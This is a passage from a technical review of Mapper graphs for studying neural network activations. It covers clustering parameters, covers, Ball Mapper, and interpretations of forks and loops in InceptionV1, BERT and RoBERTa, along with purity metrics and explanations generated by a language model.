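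The elbow rule also has a weakness specific to Mapper, because researchers normally apply it to the whole cloud, while DBSCAN counts neighbours within one slice at a time. A point near the end of an interval loses any neighbours outside that interval. Adding intervals therefore tends to produce more noise points, even if ε and minPts stay the same.

Anyone comparing layers or conditions must decide whether to choose ε again for each one. Rathore and colleagues built graphs for InceptionV1 both ways, with each layer's elbow value and with a fixed radius of 1,000. The fixed radius is little more than half the elbow value at mixed4a but almost four times that at mixed5b, where it can join points that the elbow value would keep apart. An adaptive radius makes more sense when distances change this much from layer to layer, but a fixed radius may be better when they change less. Purvine and colleagues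 kept ε the same when they added noise to their images, so any change in the graph had to come from the activations.

HDBSCAN removes the need to choose ε. It considers all radii, builds a tree showing how clusters split as the radius shrinks, and keeps the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total stability. A cluster's stability is the sum, over its points, of how long each point stays in the cluster as the radius shrinks. The main setting is the minimum cluster size. HDBSCAN can find dense and sparse clusters in the same slice, which DBSCAN with a single ε often can't. But by default, the most widely used implementation either splits a slice into at least two clusters or labels all of it as noise. This is a problem for Mapper because many slices of a simple shape should each become a single node.

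HDBSCAN also discards points, and how many depends on the lens. With the fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Rair and colleagues lost 2 to 4 per cent of the tweets with eccentricity as the lens, but 20 to 27 per cent with the class-based lens and about the same with the first principal component. They consider these losses acceptable, but suggest that ambiguous tweets and those near the class boundary are more likely to be discarded. Removing such tweets would make the remaining clusters look more cleanly divided by class, so losing about a quarter of the data could bias a study of ambiguity.

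### Published settings

The table below lists the settings used in several studies of activations. The last column is the number of points divided by the number of intervals, ignoring overlap.

| Study and network | Points | Lens | Intervals | Overlap | Clustering | Points per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues, InceptionV1 | 300,000 | norm | 70 | 20, 30 or 50% | DBSCAN, minPts 5, ε = 1,000 or 260 to 1,750 by layer | 4,286 |
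| Rathore and colleagues, BERT | 81,857 | norm | mostly 80 | 30 or 40% | DBSCAN | 1,023 |
| Purvine and colleagues, ResNet-18, one random position per image | 50,000 | norm | 40 | 25% | DBSCAN, minPts 5, ε = 4.22 to 8.71 by layer | 1,250 |
| Rair and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large | 856 to 1,292 | six, one at a time | 40 | 30% | HDBSCAN, cosine distance, smallest cluster 2 | 21 to 32 |
| Yan and colleagues, BERT and ModernBERT | 27,504 | norm | 50, density-based | 30% | DBSCAN, minPts 5, ε = median distance to fifth neighbour | 550 |

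The studies use fairly similar numbers of intervals, but the number of points per interval differs by a factor of up to 200. A node in the InceptionV1 graphs can summarise thousands of activation vectors, while a node in the RoBERTa-Large graphs may contain only two tweets. Copying "40 intervals and 30 per cent overlap" from one study to another therefore doesn't reproduce the first study's level of detail. Values of ε transfer even less well because they depend on the scale of each network's activations. Purvine and colleagues needed values between 25 and 56 for the last layers of four networks trained on ImageNet, several times their values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

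Researchers chose most of these settings by looking at the graphs. Purvine and colleagues tuned the number of intervals, the overlap and minPts by hand, and used the elbow rule only for ε. Yan and colleagues reduced ε after a pilot study with three users, partly to simplify the graphs. For the same layer of ResNet-18, Rathore and colleagues present one fork from a graph with 40 intervals and 20 per cent overlap, and another from a graph with 100 intervals and 40 per cent overlap.

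Tuning by eye is reasonable for exploring data, but it makes the resulting graph weaker evidence. If someone tries twenty settings and publishes the graph with the clearest fork, that fork is more likely to be due to chance. Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust the parameters until they see what they want to see. The simplest protection is to fix the settings before looking at the labels and also publish the graphs from neighbouring settings. There are also more formal tests of stability.

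### Automatic covers

Several methods try to choose the cover automatically. Rathore and colleagues considered a statistical method by Carrière, Michel and Oudot, which selects Mapper's parameters when the points are a large enough sample from a well-behaved probability distribution. They decided against it because they couldn't verify that activation vectors come from such a distribution, or that 300,000 of them are a large enough sample.

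G-Mapper makes a weaker assumption and learns the intervals from the lens values. It starts with a coarse cover, such as one interval containing every value, and tests whether the lens values in an interval follow a normal distribution. If they clearly don't, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them and splits the interval in two, using the fitted means and spreads to place the new intervals. It repeats this until every interval passes the test or none can be split further.

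G-Mapper adapts the intervals to the data, so the user no longer sets the number of intervals but must still set how strict the test is and how much the new intervals overlap. G-Mapper also uses only the lens values. If two arms have the same range of norms, and the combined distribution of those norms is close to normal, the test gives no reason to split the interval that contains the fork. This is a concern for activations because the norms in InceptionV1 are bell-shaped, although their long tails could still trigger some splits.

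Other variants soften the boundaries between intervals. F-Mapper applies fuzzy clustering to the lens values, which gives each point a degree of membership in every group. It then places the point in each group where its membership exceeds a threshold. Soft Mapper makes membership random, so it produces a probability distribution over graphs instead of a single graph. Its main purpose is to let a computer improve the lens by small adjustments, which is difficult when a tiny change in a lens value can suddenly add or remove an edge.

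### Ball Mapper

Ball Mapper builds a graph without a lens, intervals or a clustering method. Manzanares and Bulauan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of the Ball Mapper Graph*, define it using a single radius ε. The method chooses landmarks from the data points so that every point is less than ε from a landmark and no two landmarks are less than ε apart. Each landmark has a ball containing all the data points less than ε away from it. The graph has one node for each ball and an edge between two nodes if their balls share a data point. Because Ball Mapper has no lens, a branch in its graph can't be a product of one.

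The graph depends on which points become landmarks. In the ten-point example with ε = 1.5, the landmarks (0,3), (0,1) and (±2,5) give a Y-shaped graph with four nodes. Replacing (0,1) with (0,0) is equally valid under the definition, but it disconnects the bottom of the stem from the rest of the graph, because the ball around (0,0) shares no data point with the ball around (0,3).

A common way to choose landmarks is to go through the points in order and make each one a landmark if no existing ball contains it. Going up the Y from the bottom gives the landmarks (0,0), (0,2), (±1,4) and (±3,6). The balls around (0,2), (−1,4) and (1,4) all contain the point (0,3), so the graph has a triangle at the junction. This loop is false because it comes from leaving out filled triangles, and no overlap setting in Ball Mapper can prevent it. Checking whether the three balls in a three-node loop share a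 point can identify this kind of false loop.

Using a single radius is another limitation, because activations are often much denser in some regions than in others. A radius small enough to show detail in a dense region may break sparse regions into isolated nodes. Yan and colleagues' tool supports both kinds of graph, but they focus on the version with a lens because it has stronger theoretical foundations and researchers have used it more often to study language model activations.

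Another problem is that a point just inside the edge of a ball counts as much as a point at its centre. Manzanares and Bulauan address this by dividing one unit of weight per point among the balls that contain it, either equally or with more for balls whose landmarks are nearer. The strength of the connection between balls i and j is then the average of wᵢ(x)wⱼ(x) over all points x, where wᵢ(x) is the share of x's weight assigned to ball i. This makes it easier to distinguish a connection based on one borderline point from one based on hundreds. The graph still depends on the landmarks, and they prove bounds on how much the weights can change only for a fixed set of balls.

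### Software and costs

KeplerMapper, an open-source Python library, is the usual starting point. Rair and colleagues used it with NetworkX, a library for analysing graphs, and Rathore and colleagues used a version modified for large data sets. Mapper Interactive, which Purvine and colleagues used and extended, lets users change the settings in a web browser and also runs from the command line. GUDHI and giotto-tda, two general libraries for topological data analysis, also include Mapper. Defaults and definitions of overlap can differ between packages, so papers should give the software's name and version along with the settings.

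Much of Mapper's computation goes into measuring distances between points. A cloud of 300,000 points has about 45 billion pairs, and a full 300,000 × 300,000 table of distances would take 720 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. With slicing, Mapper only has to compare points in the same slice. If the lens values are evenly spread, using n intervals with overlap p reduces the number of comparisons to about 1/(n(1 − p)²) of the total, or roughly one thirty-fourth for 70 intervals with 30 per cent overlap. The reduction is smaller when many points have similar lens values, and raising the overlap to 50 per cent roughly doubles the number of comparisons.

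Rathore and colleagues built their graphs of 300,000 points on servers with 128 to 256 processor cores and 504 to 1,024 gigabytes of memory. Each graph took about 15 minutes for a layer with 256 dimensions and 25 to 30 minutes for one with 1,024. Choosing ε took much less computation, about 5 minutes per layer on a four-core workstation, because they used an approximate nearest-neighbour search. Smaller studies need far less computing power, and Purvine and colleagues handled 13,000 ImageNet images on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

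For image networks, building the graph may take less time than making images for its nodes. Rathore and colleagues needed another 2.5 to 6 hours per graph, using graphics processors, to synthesise an image for the average activation of each node. Trying ten combinations of settings is therefore practical if the researcher compares the graphs without images, but slow if every graph needs them.

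## Reading branches and loops in one layer

In a drawing of a Mapper graph, the size and colour of the nodes and the thickness of the edges convey information about the clusters. Other visual features, such as a node's position on the page, have no meaning.

### Nodes, edges and chains

Rathore and colleagues draw larger nodes for clusters with more activation vectors. They colour each node by the average norm of its vectors, which is the mean value of the lens, so colour shows whether the node holds weak or strong responses. Selecting a node shows its three most common classes, each class's share of the cluster, and up to five photographs from each class. The shares matter when there are 1,000 classes, because the top three may make up only a small part of a cluster.

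The thickness of an edge reflects how much its two clusters overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of shared points divided by the number of distinct points in the two clusters combined. Its value depends partly on the cover. If points are spread evenly and neighbouring intervals overlap by a proportion p, two successive clusters in a chain have J = p / (2 − p), or 0.18 at 30 per cent overlap. If the next slice instead splits into two equal clusters, each edge at the fork has J = 0.11, so somewhat thinner edges at a fork are normal. Checking the number of shared points also helps, because J can be based on very little data. For example, two clusters of six points that share two have J = 0.2, which is higher than the 0.18 in the chain.

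Most programs place the nodes with a force-directed layout, which treats edges as springs and makes nodes repel each other. This layout sets the angle between two branches and the distance between two components on the page. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) drew separate graphs of the same words at two stages of a model's training. Matching regions landed in unrelated places, so they added a force between nodes with shared words to line the graphs up.

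A chain of nodes is a sequence of clusters in which each shares points with the next. With a single lens and an overlap below one half, an edge can only join clusters from neighbouring intervals, so each step along a chain moves up or down by one interval. *Explainable Mapper*, by Yan and colleagues, describes a chain in layer 6 of a BERT model they fine-tuned to classify the senses of prepositions and similar words. The chain runs from uses of "since" about time to uses that give a cause or condition. Each step also changes the range of norms, so the chain may not be a smooth path between the two meanings. A chain also doesn't show that the points lie along a curve, because Mapper would cut a single round blob spanning 20 intervals into a chain of 20 nodes.

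Separate components have no chain of shared points between them at the chosen settings. For the last layer of the same model, Yan and colleagues built graphs with 20, 50 and 80 intervals. With 20, a single component contained words labelled social relation, originator or agent. With 50, the originator words had split off, and with 80 all three groups were almost fully separate. Readers therefore can't use the number of components to count the groups the layer distinguishes unless that number stays the same over a range of settings.

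### What a branch means

Suppose B is a cluster from one interval and shares points with C and D, two clusters from the next interval up. B is then a branching node. The points in C and D have similar norms, but DBSCAN found no chain of closely spaced points connecting the two clusters within their slice. It did find such chains in B's slice. A branch therefore means that groups of activations overlap in one range of lens values and are separate in the neighbouring range. The groups can separate as responses get stronger or as they get weaker.

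A branch does not by itself show a decision or a step in the network's computation. All the points come from one layer, and in TopoAct each comes from a different photograph, so no photograph moves from the branching node into an arm. Rathore and colleagues describe the activation space as bifurcating to differentiate features further, which readers can easily mistake for a description of a process. To show that the network uses the difference between two arms, researchers would have to change the input or the activations and observe the output, as Carter and colleagues did when they pasted baseballs onto pictures of whales.

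The norm lens also makes some forks likely, because the distance between two vectors at a fixed angle grows in proportion to their length. Two vectors of length r at an angle θ are 2r sin(θ/2) apart, so two narrow bundles 60 degrees apart are separated by about the length of their vectors. If DBSCAN's radius ε is 1,000, it can merge the bundles where the vectors are 800 long but separates them where they are 1,200 long. The Mapper graph is then a V or a Y, even though the angle between the bundles is the same at every length. Near the origin, merging is unavoidable because any two vectors shorter than ε/2 are within ε of each other, whatever they represent.

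In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues found the most common pattern in image classifiers, a central region of nodes with mixed labels and low norms, from which branches with single labels and higher norms extend. The branches are good evidence that the classes' activation vectors point in different directions. The mixed centre is weaker evidence that the network confuses the classes when it responds weakly, because short vectors are close together whatever their directions. Rathore and colleagues found a node in a late layer of ResNet-18 that splits into a branch of frogs and a branch of cats, and suggested that the two animals have similar postures. That may be right, but two unrelated classes could also meet in a node because their vectors are short.

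Clustering by cosine distance, with the norm still as the lens, would help show whether a fork reflects direction or vector length. If the fork remains, the two groups diverge in direction as the norm changes. Otherwise, the fork depended on vector length, although the groups may still differ in direction at every norm.

### From a node to a picture

To turn a node's average activation vector into an image, feature visualization starts with random noise. The network processes this image and produces an activation vector h, and the program adjusts the image slightly to increase the score

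(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ,

where v is the node's average vector. It repeats this many times.

The score is the dot product h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The dot product alone can be high for a long vector that points mostly in another direction. For example, if v = (1, 0), the dot product is 10 for h = (10, 30) but 8 for h = (8, 1), although (8, 1) points almost exactly along v. With n = 1, the scores become 3.2 and 7.9, so (8, 1) scores higher. The program also shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts between steps, so that the result doesn't depend on a fragile arrangement of pixels.

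Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that the images can be abstract and hard to interpret, partly because of the optimisation and partly because of cluster size. Averaging causes a further problem. If half of a cluster consists of bird faces and half of dog faces, the average may lie between the two groups, where there are no activations. The image will then look like a blend even if no photograph produced a blended response. A branching node whose image combines features from both arms is therefore weak evidence of a transitional feature.

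The example photographs can mislead because each activation vector comes from one random position, but a viewer sees the whole photograph. If several photographs in a node include people, the vectors may still come from their clothes, a ball or the background. TopoAct partly addresses this by displaying a synthesised image for each example's vector as well as for the average. However, it displays at most 15 examples per node, or about 4 per cent of a node with 381 vectors.

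### Forks and loops in InceptionV1

Rathore and colleagues describe three forks and two loops in detail. All five come from graphs with 70 intervals and 30 per cent overlap.

| Structure | Layer | ε | Nodes | What the nodes appear to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg–face fork | mixed4c | 1,330 (elbow) | branching node of 381 vectors | animal legs on one arm, human faces on the other |
| Wheel–tread fork | mixed4c | 1,330 (elbow) | branching node of 136 vectors | dark round swirls on one arm, tread-like texture on the other |
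| Bird–mammal fork | mixed5a | 1,000 (fixed) | branching node of 398 vectors | eyes and beaks on one arm, eyes and snouts on the other |
| Fur–nose–ear–eye loop | mixed4d | 1,000 (fixed) | six nodes | parts of dogs and foxes |
| Face–body–leg loop | mixed5a | 790 (elbow) | six nodes | parts of birds |

The leg–face fork shows why class names alone can mislead. The three most common classes in its branching node are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig, which seem unrelated. Rugby photographs contain both legs and faces, elephant photographs have prominent legs, and wig photographs usually include a face. The top classes along one arm are breeds of dogs and horses, and the synthesised images resemble legs. The classes along the other arm have no obvious connection with faces, but their photographs all include people, often in close-up. This interpretation is plausible but relies heavily on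 whole photographs. The fork was not visible in t-SNE or UMAP maps of the same layer.

In the wheel–tread fork, every cluster contains road vehicles, such as minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines. The arms therefore seem to separate parts or textures of a vehicle rather than types of vehicle. This makes sense because each point in the cloud comes from a single image position, and the patch around a tyre can look much the same on a van and a limousine.

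The bird–mammal fork follows the classes more closely. Its branching node includes oystercatchers, a type of wading bird, and Brittany spaniels. One arm contains mainly birds, such as bee-eaters, robins and lorikeets, and the other has dogs, wolves and foxes. Colour and texture vary along both arms. This is the most convincing of the three forks because the class labels support the interpretation of the images, which doesn't depend on identifying blurry shapes as legs.

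The branching nodes are small. The largest contains about 390 of the 300,000 vectors (0.13 per cent), while an average slice of the cloud contains more than 4,000. These forks are local features and don't imply that all of mixed4c is organised around legs and faces. Rathore and colleagues preferred examples with relatively small clusters because their average images are more meaningful.

They also looked at the largest component in mixed5b, a later layer, and found two nodes with many neighbours. One node's neighbours contained square objects such as envelopes, round ones such as bowls, pointed ones such as hammers, and beer bottles. The other node's neighbours had the same four kinds of shape but almost entirely different classes, including vests, mashed potato, ladles and whiskey jugs. They suggest that the layer may have a repeating structure, but call this speculative. The caution is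 warranted because ImageNet has so many household objects that a viewer could probably find these four shapes around many nodes.

### Is a loop of body parts really circular?

Some quantities are circular, such as the orientation of an edge, which returns to its starting value after a half turn. A cloud of activations that varied only with such a quantity could form a ring. Rathore and colleagues claim only that some of their loops seem to capture different aspects of the same kind of object, but a reader might still take the picture of a ring as evidence of a circular variable.

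The norm lens limits what these loops can show. Each edge moves up or down one interval, so a trip around a loop must go up as many times as it goes down, and every loop has an even number of nodes. The simplest six-node loop has one cluster at the weak end, two in each of the next two intervals, and one at the strong end, forming a fork whose arms meet again. This could happen because the points lie on a ring, but there are two other explanations. The layer might represent two distinct patterns, with mixed patches joining them at both ends, which would leave a real hole in the cloud without any quantity that varies steadily around it. Or the hole might exist only in the sample, because too few photographs fell in the middle.

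The first loop, in mixed4d, is difficult to read as a circular variable. Going clockwise, the nodes seem to capture body fur, fur around the nose, ears in two successive nodes, an unclear mixture, and then eyes and noses. These parts of a dog have no obvious cyclic order. Without the unclear node, which includes foxes, Siamese cats and hogs, the other five nodes form an open chain.

The bird loop has a similar weak point. Three of its nodes appear to capture left-facing profiles of birds' heads, and three others, less clearly, appear to capture bodies and legs. One of the body nodes mixes partridges and ruffed grouse with leopards and jaguars, apparently because of their patterned feathers and fur. If the loop depends on that node, it may close because of a resemblance in texture rather than bird anatomy. The birds' colour changes from red to blue to brown along one side of the loop, but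 this could equally happen along a chain.

By contrast, persistent homology confirmed Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's circle of steadily rotating edge detectors. A fair test would hold the TopoAct loops to both standards. Persistent homology on the points in the six nodes should find one loop that lasts much longer than any other, and patches placed in order around it should change gradually in a way that a viewer can identify without knowing the order. Until a loop passes such a test, it is safer to interpret it as overlapping clusters.

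An easier check is to change ε. At mixed4d, the elbow value was 980, almost the same as the fixed value of 1,000, so comparing Rathore and colleagues' two versions of that graph would hardly test the loop. At mixed5a, the bird loop comes from a graph with ε = 790 and the bird–mammal fork from one with ε = 1,000. Both structures would be more credible if they appeared in both graphs.

### Forks among words in BERT

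Rathore and colleagues ran BERT on sentences from the Georgetown University Multilayer (GUM) corpus, a collection of annotated English texts. Anyone can read the sentences in a node, which avoids the problems of feature visualization. Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in language processing, helped interpret the graphs.

The clearest example is the word "in". In layer 9, with 100 intervals and 30 per cent overlap, a node of prepositions splits into two arms, one containing uses of "in" about time and the other containing uses about place. Since the word is the same in both arms, the difference must come from the surrounding text. Linguists had independently drawn the same distinction in a project to classify the meanings of prepositions. The arms may still reflect neighbouring words, such as the names of months and cities, more than a general notion of time or place.

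In layer 12, a chain that mixes "me" and "my" divides into an arm with "me" and an arm with "my". The split itself is less surprising, because BERT gives the two words different vectors from the start. However, the "my" arm includes the sentence "I was riding on me bike", in which a dialect speaker uses "me" to mean "my". BERT's vector for that token is evidently closer to those of possessives than its spelling would suggest, though this is only one sentence.

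The senses of "water" are less distinct. In layer 9, some nodes contain uses related to the sea, along with words like "marine" and "waves". Another contains cooking uses, such as "2 cups water (or broth)", and connects to other liquids in recipes. But at least one node in the same structure mixes uses about rain, rinsing food and the ocean. This supports the claim that context affects where "water" appears in the graph, but not that layer 9 has a separate region for each sense.

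Rathore and colleagues give three further examples, two of them in layer 9. In one, words about art and museums lead to a fork between "portrait" and "painting" on one side and "photo" and "shot" on the other. In the other, "after" and "when" separate in a way they found hard to characterise, possibly because "when" can introduce an explanation as well as a time. In layer 3, a node of adjectives splits into words for size, such as "bigger", and words for quality, such as "best". The adjective and photography forks may reflect the words themselves more than their context.

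Rathore and colleagues chose all of these examples by eye, and the settings vary between them. They mention that the BERT graphs also contain clusters and connections that look noisy, but don't count them. We therefore can't tell what proportion of forks have a clear meaning.

### Later evidence

TopoAct was published in 2021, and InceptionV1 and BERT are now old models. The three later studies below support some of its general findings, but they are not independent replications because Bei Wang of the University of Utah is an author of all three and of TopoAct.

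Purvine and colleagues built graphs for the last layers of ResNet-18, InceptionV1, Inception V3 and AlexNet, using 1,300 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. They report that these networks show the branching structures they had seen in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This is evidence that class-aligned branches are common in the last layers of image classifiers. Their experiment doesn't test the leg–face or wheel–tread forks, which come from a middle layer and involve parts of images instead of classes.

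Yan and colleagues report that *Explainable Mapper* reproduces earlier findings about the language model BERT. In layer 5 of their further-trained model, for example, the word "as" falls into two components, one with comparisons such as "twice as much" and the other with roles such as "As a nurse". These results are less surprising than TopoAct's, because training on labelled word senses directly encourages a model to separate them. Models with the same training also differ in the details. Yan and colleagues found that a small version of BERT mixed two senses of "from" in one component, while RoBERTa put them in different components. In DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, one sense stayed separate and the other merged with possessives such as "my" and "their". *TopoAlign* also reports components that match single word senses after training on those senses, so this too is weak evidence about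 models without such training.

The most important negative result is that the patterns Yan and colleagues found in BERT were largely absent from ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, or appeared there only in isolated nodes. BERT's middle layers had groups such as months and compound adjectives like "five-year", and its layer 11 had a set of African countries that forks into financial and political contexts. Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may spread information out more, with fewer tight local clusters. A norm lens and DBSCAN may instead suit the scale and density of BERT's activations better than ModernBERT's. Trying other lenses and cosine distance on ModernBERT would help distinguish these explanations.

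## Explaining the nodes and scoring them against labels

If someone looks at the photographs in a node and calls it "animal legs", that label is a guess that others can't easily check. The guess becomes testable once it predicts something, such as the dataset labels of the node's points or which new inputs will fall in the node. Most published tests use dataset labels because counting them takes no judgement.

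### Purity of nodes, points and classes

Purvine and colleagues define three measures of purity, each built from the one before. The node-wise purity of node i is

αᵢ = 1 / cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of different classes in the node. The point-wise purity βₓ of a point x is the average of αᵢ over all the nodes that contain x. The class-wise purity γₖ of a class k is the average of βₓ over all the points in that class. For example, if a photograph of a deer is in one node that contains only deer and another that contains deer and horses, its point-wise purity is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75.

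Node-wise purity depends only on how many classes are present in a node, not on their shares. A node with 99 deer and 1 horse scores 1/2, and so does a node with 50 of each. Majority purity, the more familiar measure, is the share of points that carry the node's most common label. It is 0.99 for the first node and 0.5 for the second. Under node-wise purity, every point in a node receives the same score, so the single horse also lowers the score of all 99 deer.

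Counting classes also penalises large nodes. Suppose a layer mixed ten equally common classes completely, so that each node was a random draw from the data. A node of 5 points would have an average purity of about 0.25, while a node of 100 points would almost always contain all ten classes and score 0.1. Two graphs can therefore differ in node-wise purity just because one has bigger nodes. This matters when comparing ways of sampling activations, because they produce point clouds of very different sizes. Purvine and colleagues found only small differences between sampling methods, with slightly higher purity for the five top foreground positions and slightly lower purity for random positions.

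Their class-wise purity generally rose with depth but stayed below 0.6 for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. One stray point from another class is enough to lower a node's purity to 0.5, so the scores can be low even though the network's last layer has clear single-class branches. Majority purity would probably give the same graphs much higher scores. The formulas also leave point-wise purity undefined for points that DBSCAN discards as noise, which can inflate a class's score.

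### Purity of components and agreement along edges

Rair and colleagues score whole components instead of nodes. Their component purity is

CP = (1 / Σ Sᵢ) · Σ (number of points in node i with label c),

where both sums run over the nodes of the component, Sᵢ is the number of points in node i, and c is the component's most common label. This is a form of majority purity, except that a point in two nodes counts twice. The label can be the true label or the one the model predicts, which gives two different scores for the same component.

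Edge agreement is the share of edges in the graph that join two nodes with the same majority label:

EA = (number of edges whose two nodes have the same majority label) / (number of edges).

Component purity and edge agreement can differ a lot. Suppose a chain has ten equally large nodes, of which the first six are nearly all deer and the last four nearly all horses. Its component purity is about 0.6, because deer make up about 60% of the component. Its edge agreement is 8/9, because only one of the nine edges joins a deer node to a horse node. Low component purity with high edge agreement therefore suggests that the label changes gradually or once along a chain, while low values of both suggest that the labels are scattered.

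The third measure, majority match, is the share of components whose most common predicted label matches their most common true label.

All of these scores need a baseline. If 79 per cent of the points have one label, a component chosen at random will have a purity of about 0.79. Edge agreement is also partly automatic, because joined nodes share points and therefore some labels.

### Offensive tweets and disagreement between annotators

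Rair and colleagues used these measures to study how a language model represents texts that people disagree about. The data set, MD-Offense, has 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five American annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority vote became its true label. The tweets fall into three groups by vote: unanimous, four to one, and three to two.

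They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 6,592 of these tweets from all three groups, using only the majority labels. They then took the 1,024-entry CLS vector for each of 3,057 test tweets from the last layer of both the original and the fine-tuned model. For each model, they built separate Mapper graphs for the three groups with six lenses: the class-based lens, the first principal component, eccentricity, the norm and two random directions.

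Fine-tuning raised component purity and edge agreement for the true labels with all six lenses, though the gains were smallest for the three-to-two tweets. In the original model's graphs, offensive and non-offensive tweets were mixed in many scattered pieces. After fine-tuning, the pieces were more uniform, but each class was still spread across several of them.

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned model. A component is "pure" if its purity is at least 90 per cent. The last three columns are averages over the six lenses.

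| Vote | Test tweets | Offensive | Model's accuracy | Components pure by true label | Components pure by prediction | Majority match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 856 | 45.1% | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% | 77.7% |
| 4–1 | 909 | 39.6% | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 5–0 | 1,292 | 21.1% | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

Almost every component has a single predicted label, even among the tweets that divided the annotators most. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model makes decisions at the level of whole regions and is overconfident about ambiguous tweets. They give three examples of tweets on which the annotators split three to two. The model labelled all three non-offensive with 96 to 97 per cent confidence, although the majority of annotators had labelled two of them offensive. In one graph of the disputed tweets, they found only one region where the predictions changed gradually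 from non-offensive to offensive.

Much of the contrast between the two purity columns follows from the model's accuracy. If every tweet in a component gets the same prediction, the share of true labels that match this prediction is the model's accuracy within that component. Accuracy falls from 95 per cent on unanimous tweets to 62 per cent on disputed ones, so purity by true label has to fall too. The 62 per cent is also not far above the 55 per cent that a model would get by calling every disputed tweet non-offensive. The model's high confidence is not very surprising, because fine-tuning on majority labels gives a model no information about how close the vote was.

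### Small clusters, separable classes and random lenses

Small clusters could inflate these results. Rair and colleagues allow clusters of only two tweets, and each component counts equally in the percentages, whether it contains two tweets or several hundred. With the label shares in the table, two random disputed tweets share a true label 50 per cent of the time, and two random unanimous tweets 67 per cent of the time. For random groups of five, the figures are 7 and 31 per cent. In the disputed group, 31.5 per cent of components are pure by true label, which could be no better than chance if most components are tiny, or far better than chance if most are large.

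Base rates also explain part of the difference in edge agreement between the groups of tweets. If two neighbouring nodes were independent random groups of five tweets, they would have the same majority label 88 per cent of the time for unanimous tweets and 52 per cent for disputed ones. Edge agreement would therefore be lower for disputed tweets even if the model had learned nothing.

However, cluster size can't explain the 98 per cent purity by prediction, because random pairs would be far less pure unless the model gave nearly all tweets the same label. More likely, the classes were already separable. The classifier computes its prediction from the same CLS vector that Mapper clusters, so two tweets with nearly identical vectors will get the same prediction unless they lie close to the decision boundary. Training also pushes the two classes apart in this layer. Components with a single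 prediction are therefore expected, and they show little more than that the classifier works as designed.

Rair and colleagues didn't get this result with every model they tested. Only 54 to 69 per cent of components were pure by prediction for BERT-Base, depending on the group of tweets, and 63 to 67 per cent for DistilBERT, though both models had nearly the same accuracy as RoBERTa-Large. Rair and colleagues describe near-perfect prediction purity as a pattern that holds across models, but their own figures don't support this. Across the models, purity by prediction is higher on average than purity by true label, although the gap is only half a percentage point for BERT-Base on unanimous tweets.

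The next table gives the share of components that are pure by true label for each lens, including the two random directions that serve as a baseline:

| Lens | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based | 40.0% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| First principal component | 42.5% | 60.6% | 89.8% |
| Eccentricity | 28.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Norm | 15.4% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Random direction 1 | 36.4% | 79.2% | 95.2% |
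| Random direction 2 | 26.3% | 55.6% | 72.7% |

One of the random directions gives the highest purity of all six lenses for two of the three groups. Purity by prediction is between 94 and 100 per cent for both random directions. The class-based lens is therefore not responsible for the pure components. Discarded tweets are not the main explanation either, because the random lenses discarded only 6 to 11 per cent of the tweets as noise, a far smaller share than the class-based lens did.

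By the same figures, a carefully chosen lens added little in this study. The percentages for the two random directions differ by 10 to 24 points, so a difference of that size between two other lenses could easily be due to chance. Some percentages also seem to be based on very few components. For disputed tweets and the norm lens, Rair and colleagues report a majority match of 50 per cent, calculated among pure components only. That figure and the 15.4 per cent in the table would fit 2 pure components out of 13, with one of the two matching.

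A random direction is also a weaker baseline than it may seem, because after successful fine-tuning even a random lens may sort tweets by class. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the line joining the class averages is typically about 1/32. If the averages are 100 units apart, they will typically be about 3 units apart along the random direction. That is three standard deviations if the tweets within a class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

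Rair and colleagues also tried five two-dimensional lenses and found similar results, with at least 95.9 per cent of components pure by prediction. Two of the five lenses have identical figures for every measure and every group of tweets, so they may not be independent checks.

A more informative test would check whether the components reveal anything beyond the predicted label. Two components of tweets that the model classifies as offensive might differ in topic or in how often the model is wrong. A researcher could find the component with the most errors in one half of the test tweets and check whether its region also has the most errors in the other half. A positive result would support the idea that the model has distinct decision regions, which high purity alone does not.

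### Explanations written by a language model

Scoring nodes against labels can only test categories that someone thought of in advance. *Explainable Mapper*, by Yan and colleagues, uses a language model to propose new ones. It covers nodes, edges, components and paths, where a path is the shortest chain between two chosen nodes. It leaves out loops because small loops in Mapper graphs can be artefacts.

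To explain a node, the program sends GPT-4o all of the node's words, each marked within its sentence. Yan and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to act as a linguist, describe in at most 50 words how the marked words are commonly used, and add three keywords. To explain an edge, the program sends the words that the two nodes share and those that occur in only one of them. To explain a path, it sends the words of each node in order.

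A second procedure then tests the explanation in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five variations of each sentence, either by changing one other word or by rephrasing the sentence, while keeping the marked word.
2. The program computes the marked word's activation vector in each variation. It keeps the variation if the average distance from this vector to the node's vectors is below the average distance between pairs of vectors in the node.
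3. GPT-4o explains the remaining variations, using the same prompt as before.
4. A small language model, MiniLM, turns both explanations into vectors, and the cosine similarity of these vectors is the consistency score.

Yan and colleagues tried the tool on two data sets. The first was STREUSLE, in which linguists have labelled the senses of prepositions and possessives. Yan's team fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-tiny, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on these labels and analysed 4,282 words. The second was the part of the Groningen Meaning Bank taken from the *CIA World Factbook*. The team ran its 2,252 sentences through BERT-base and ModernBERT without fine-tuning either model.

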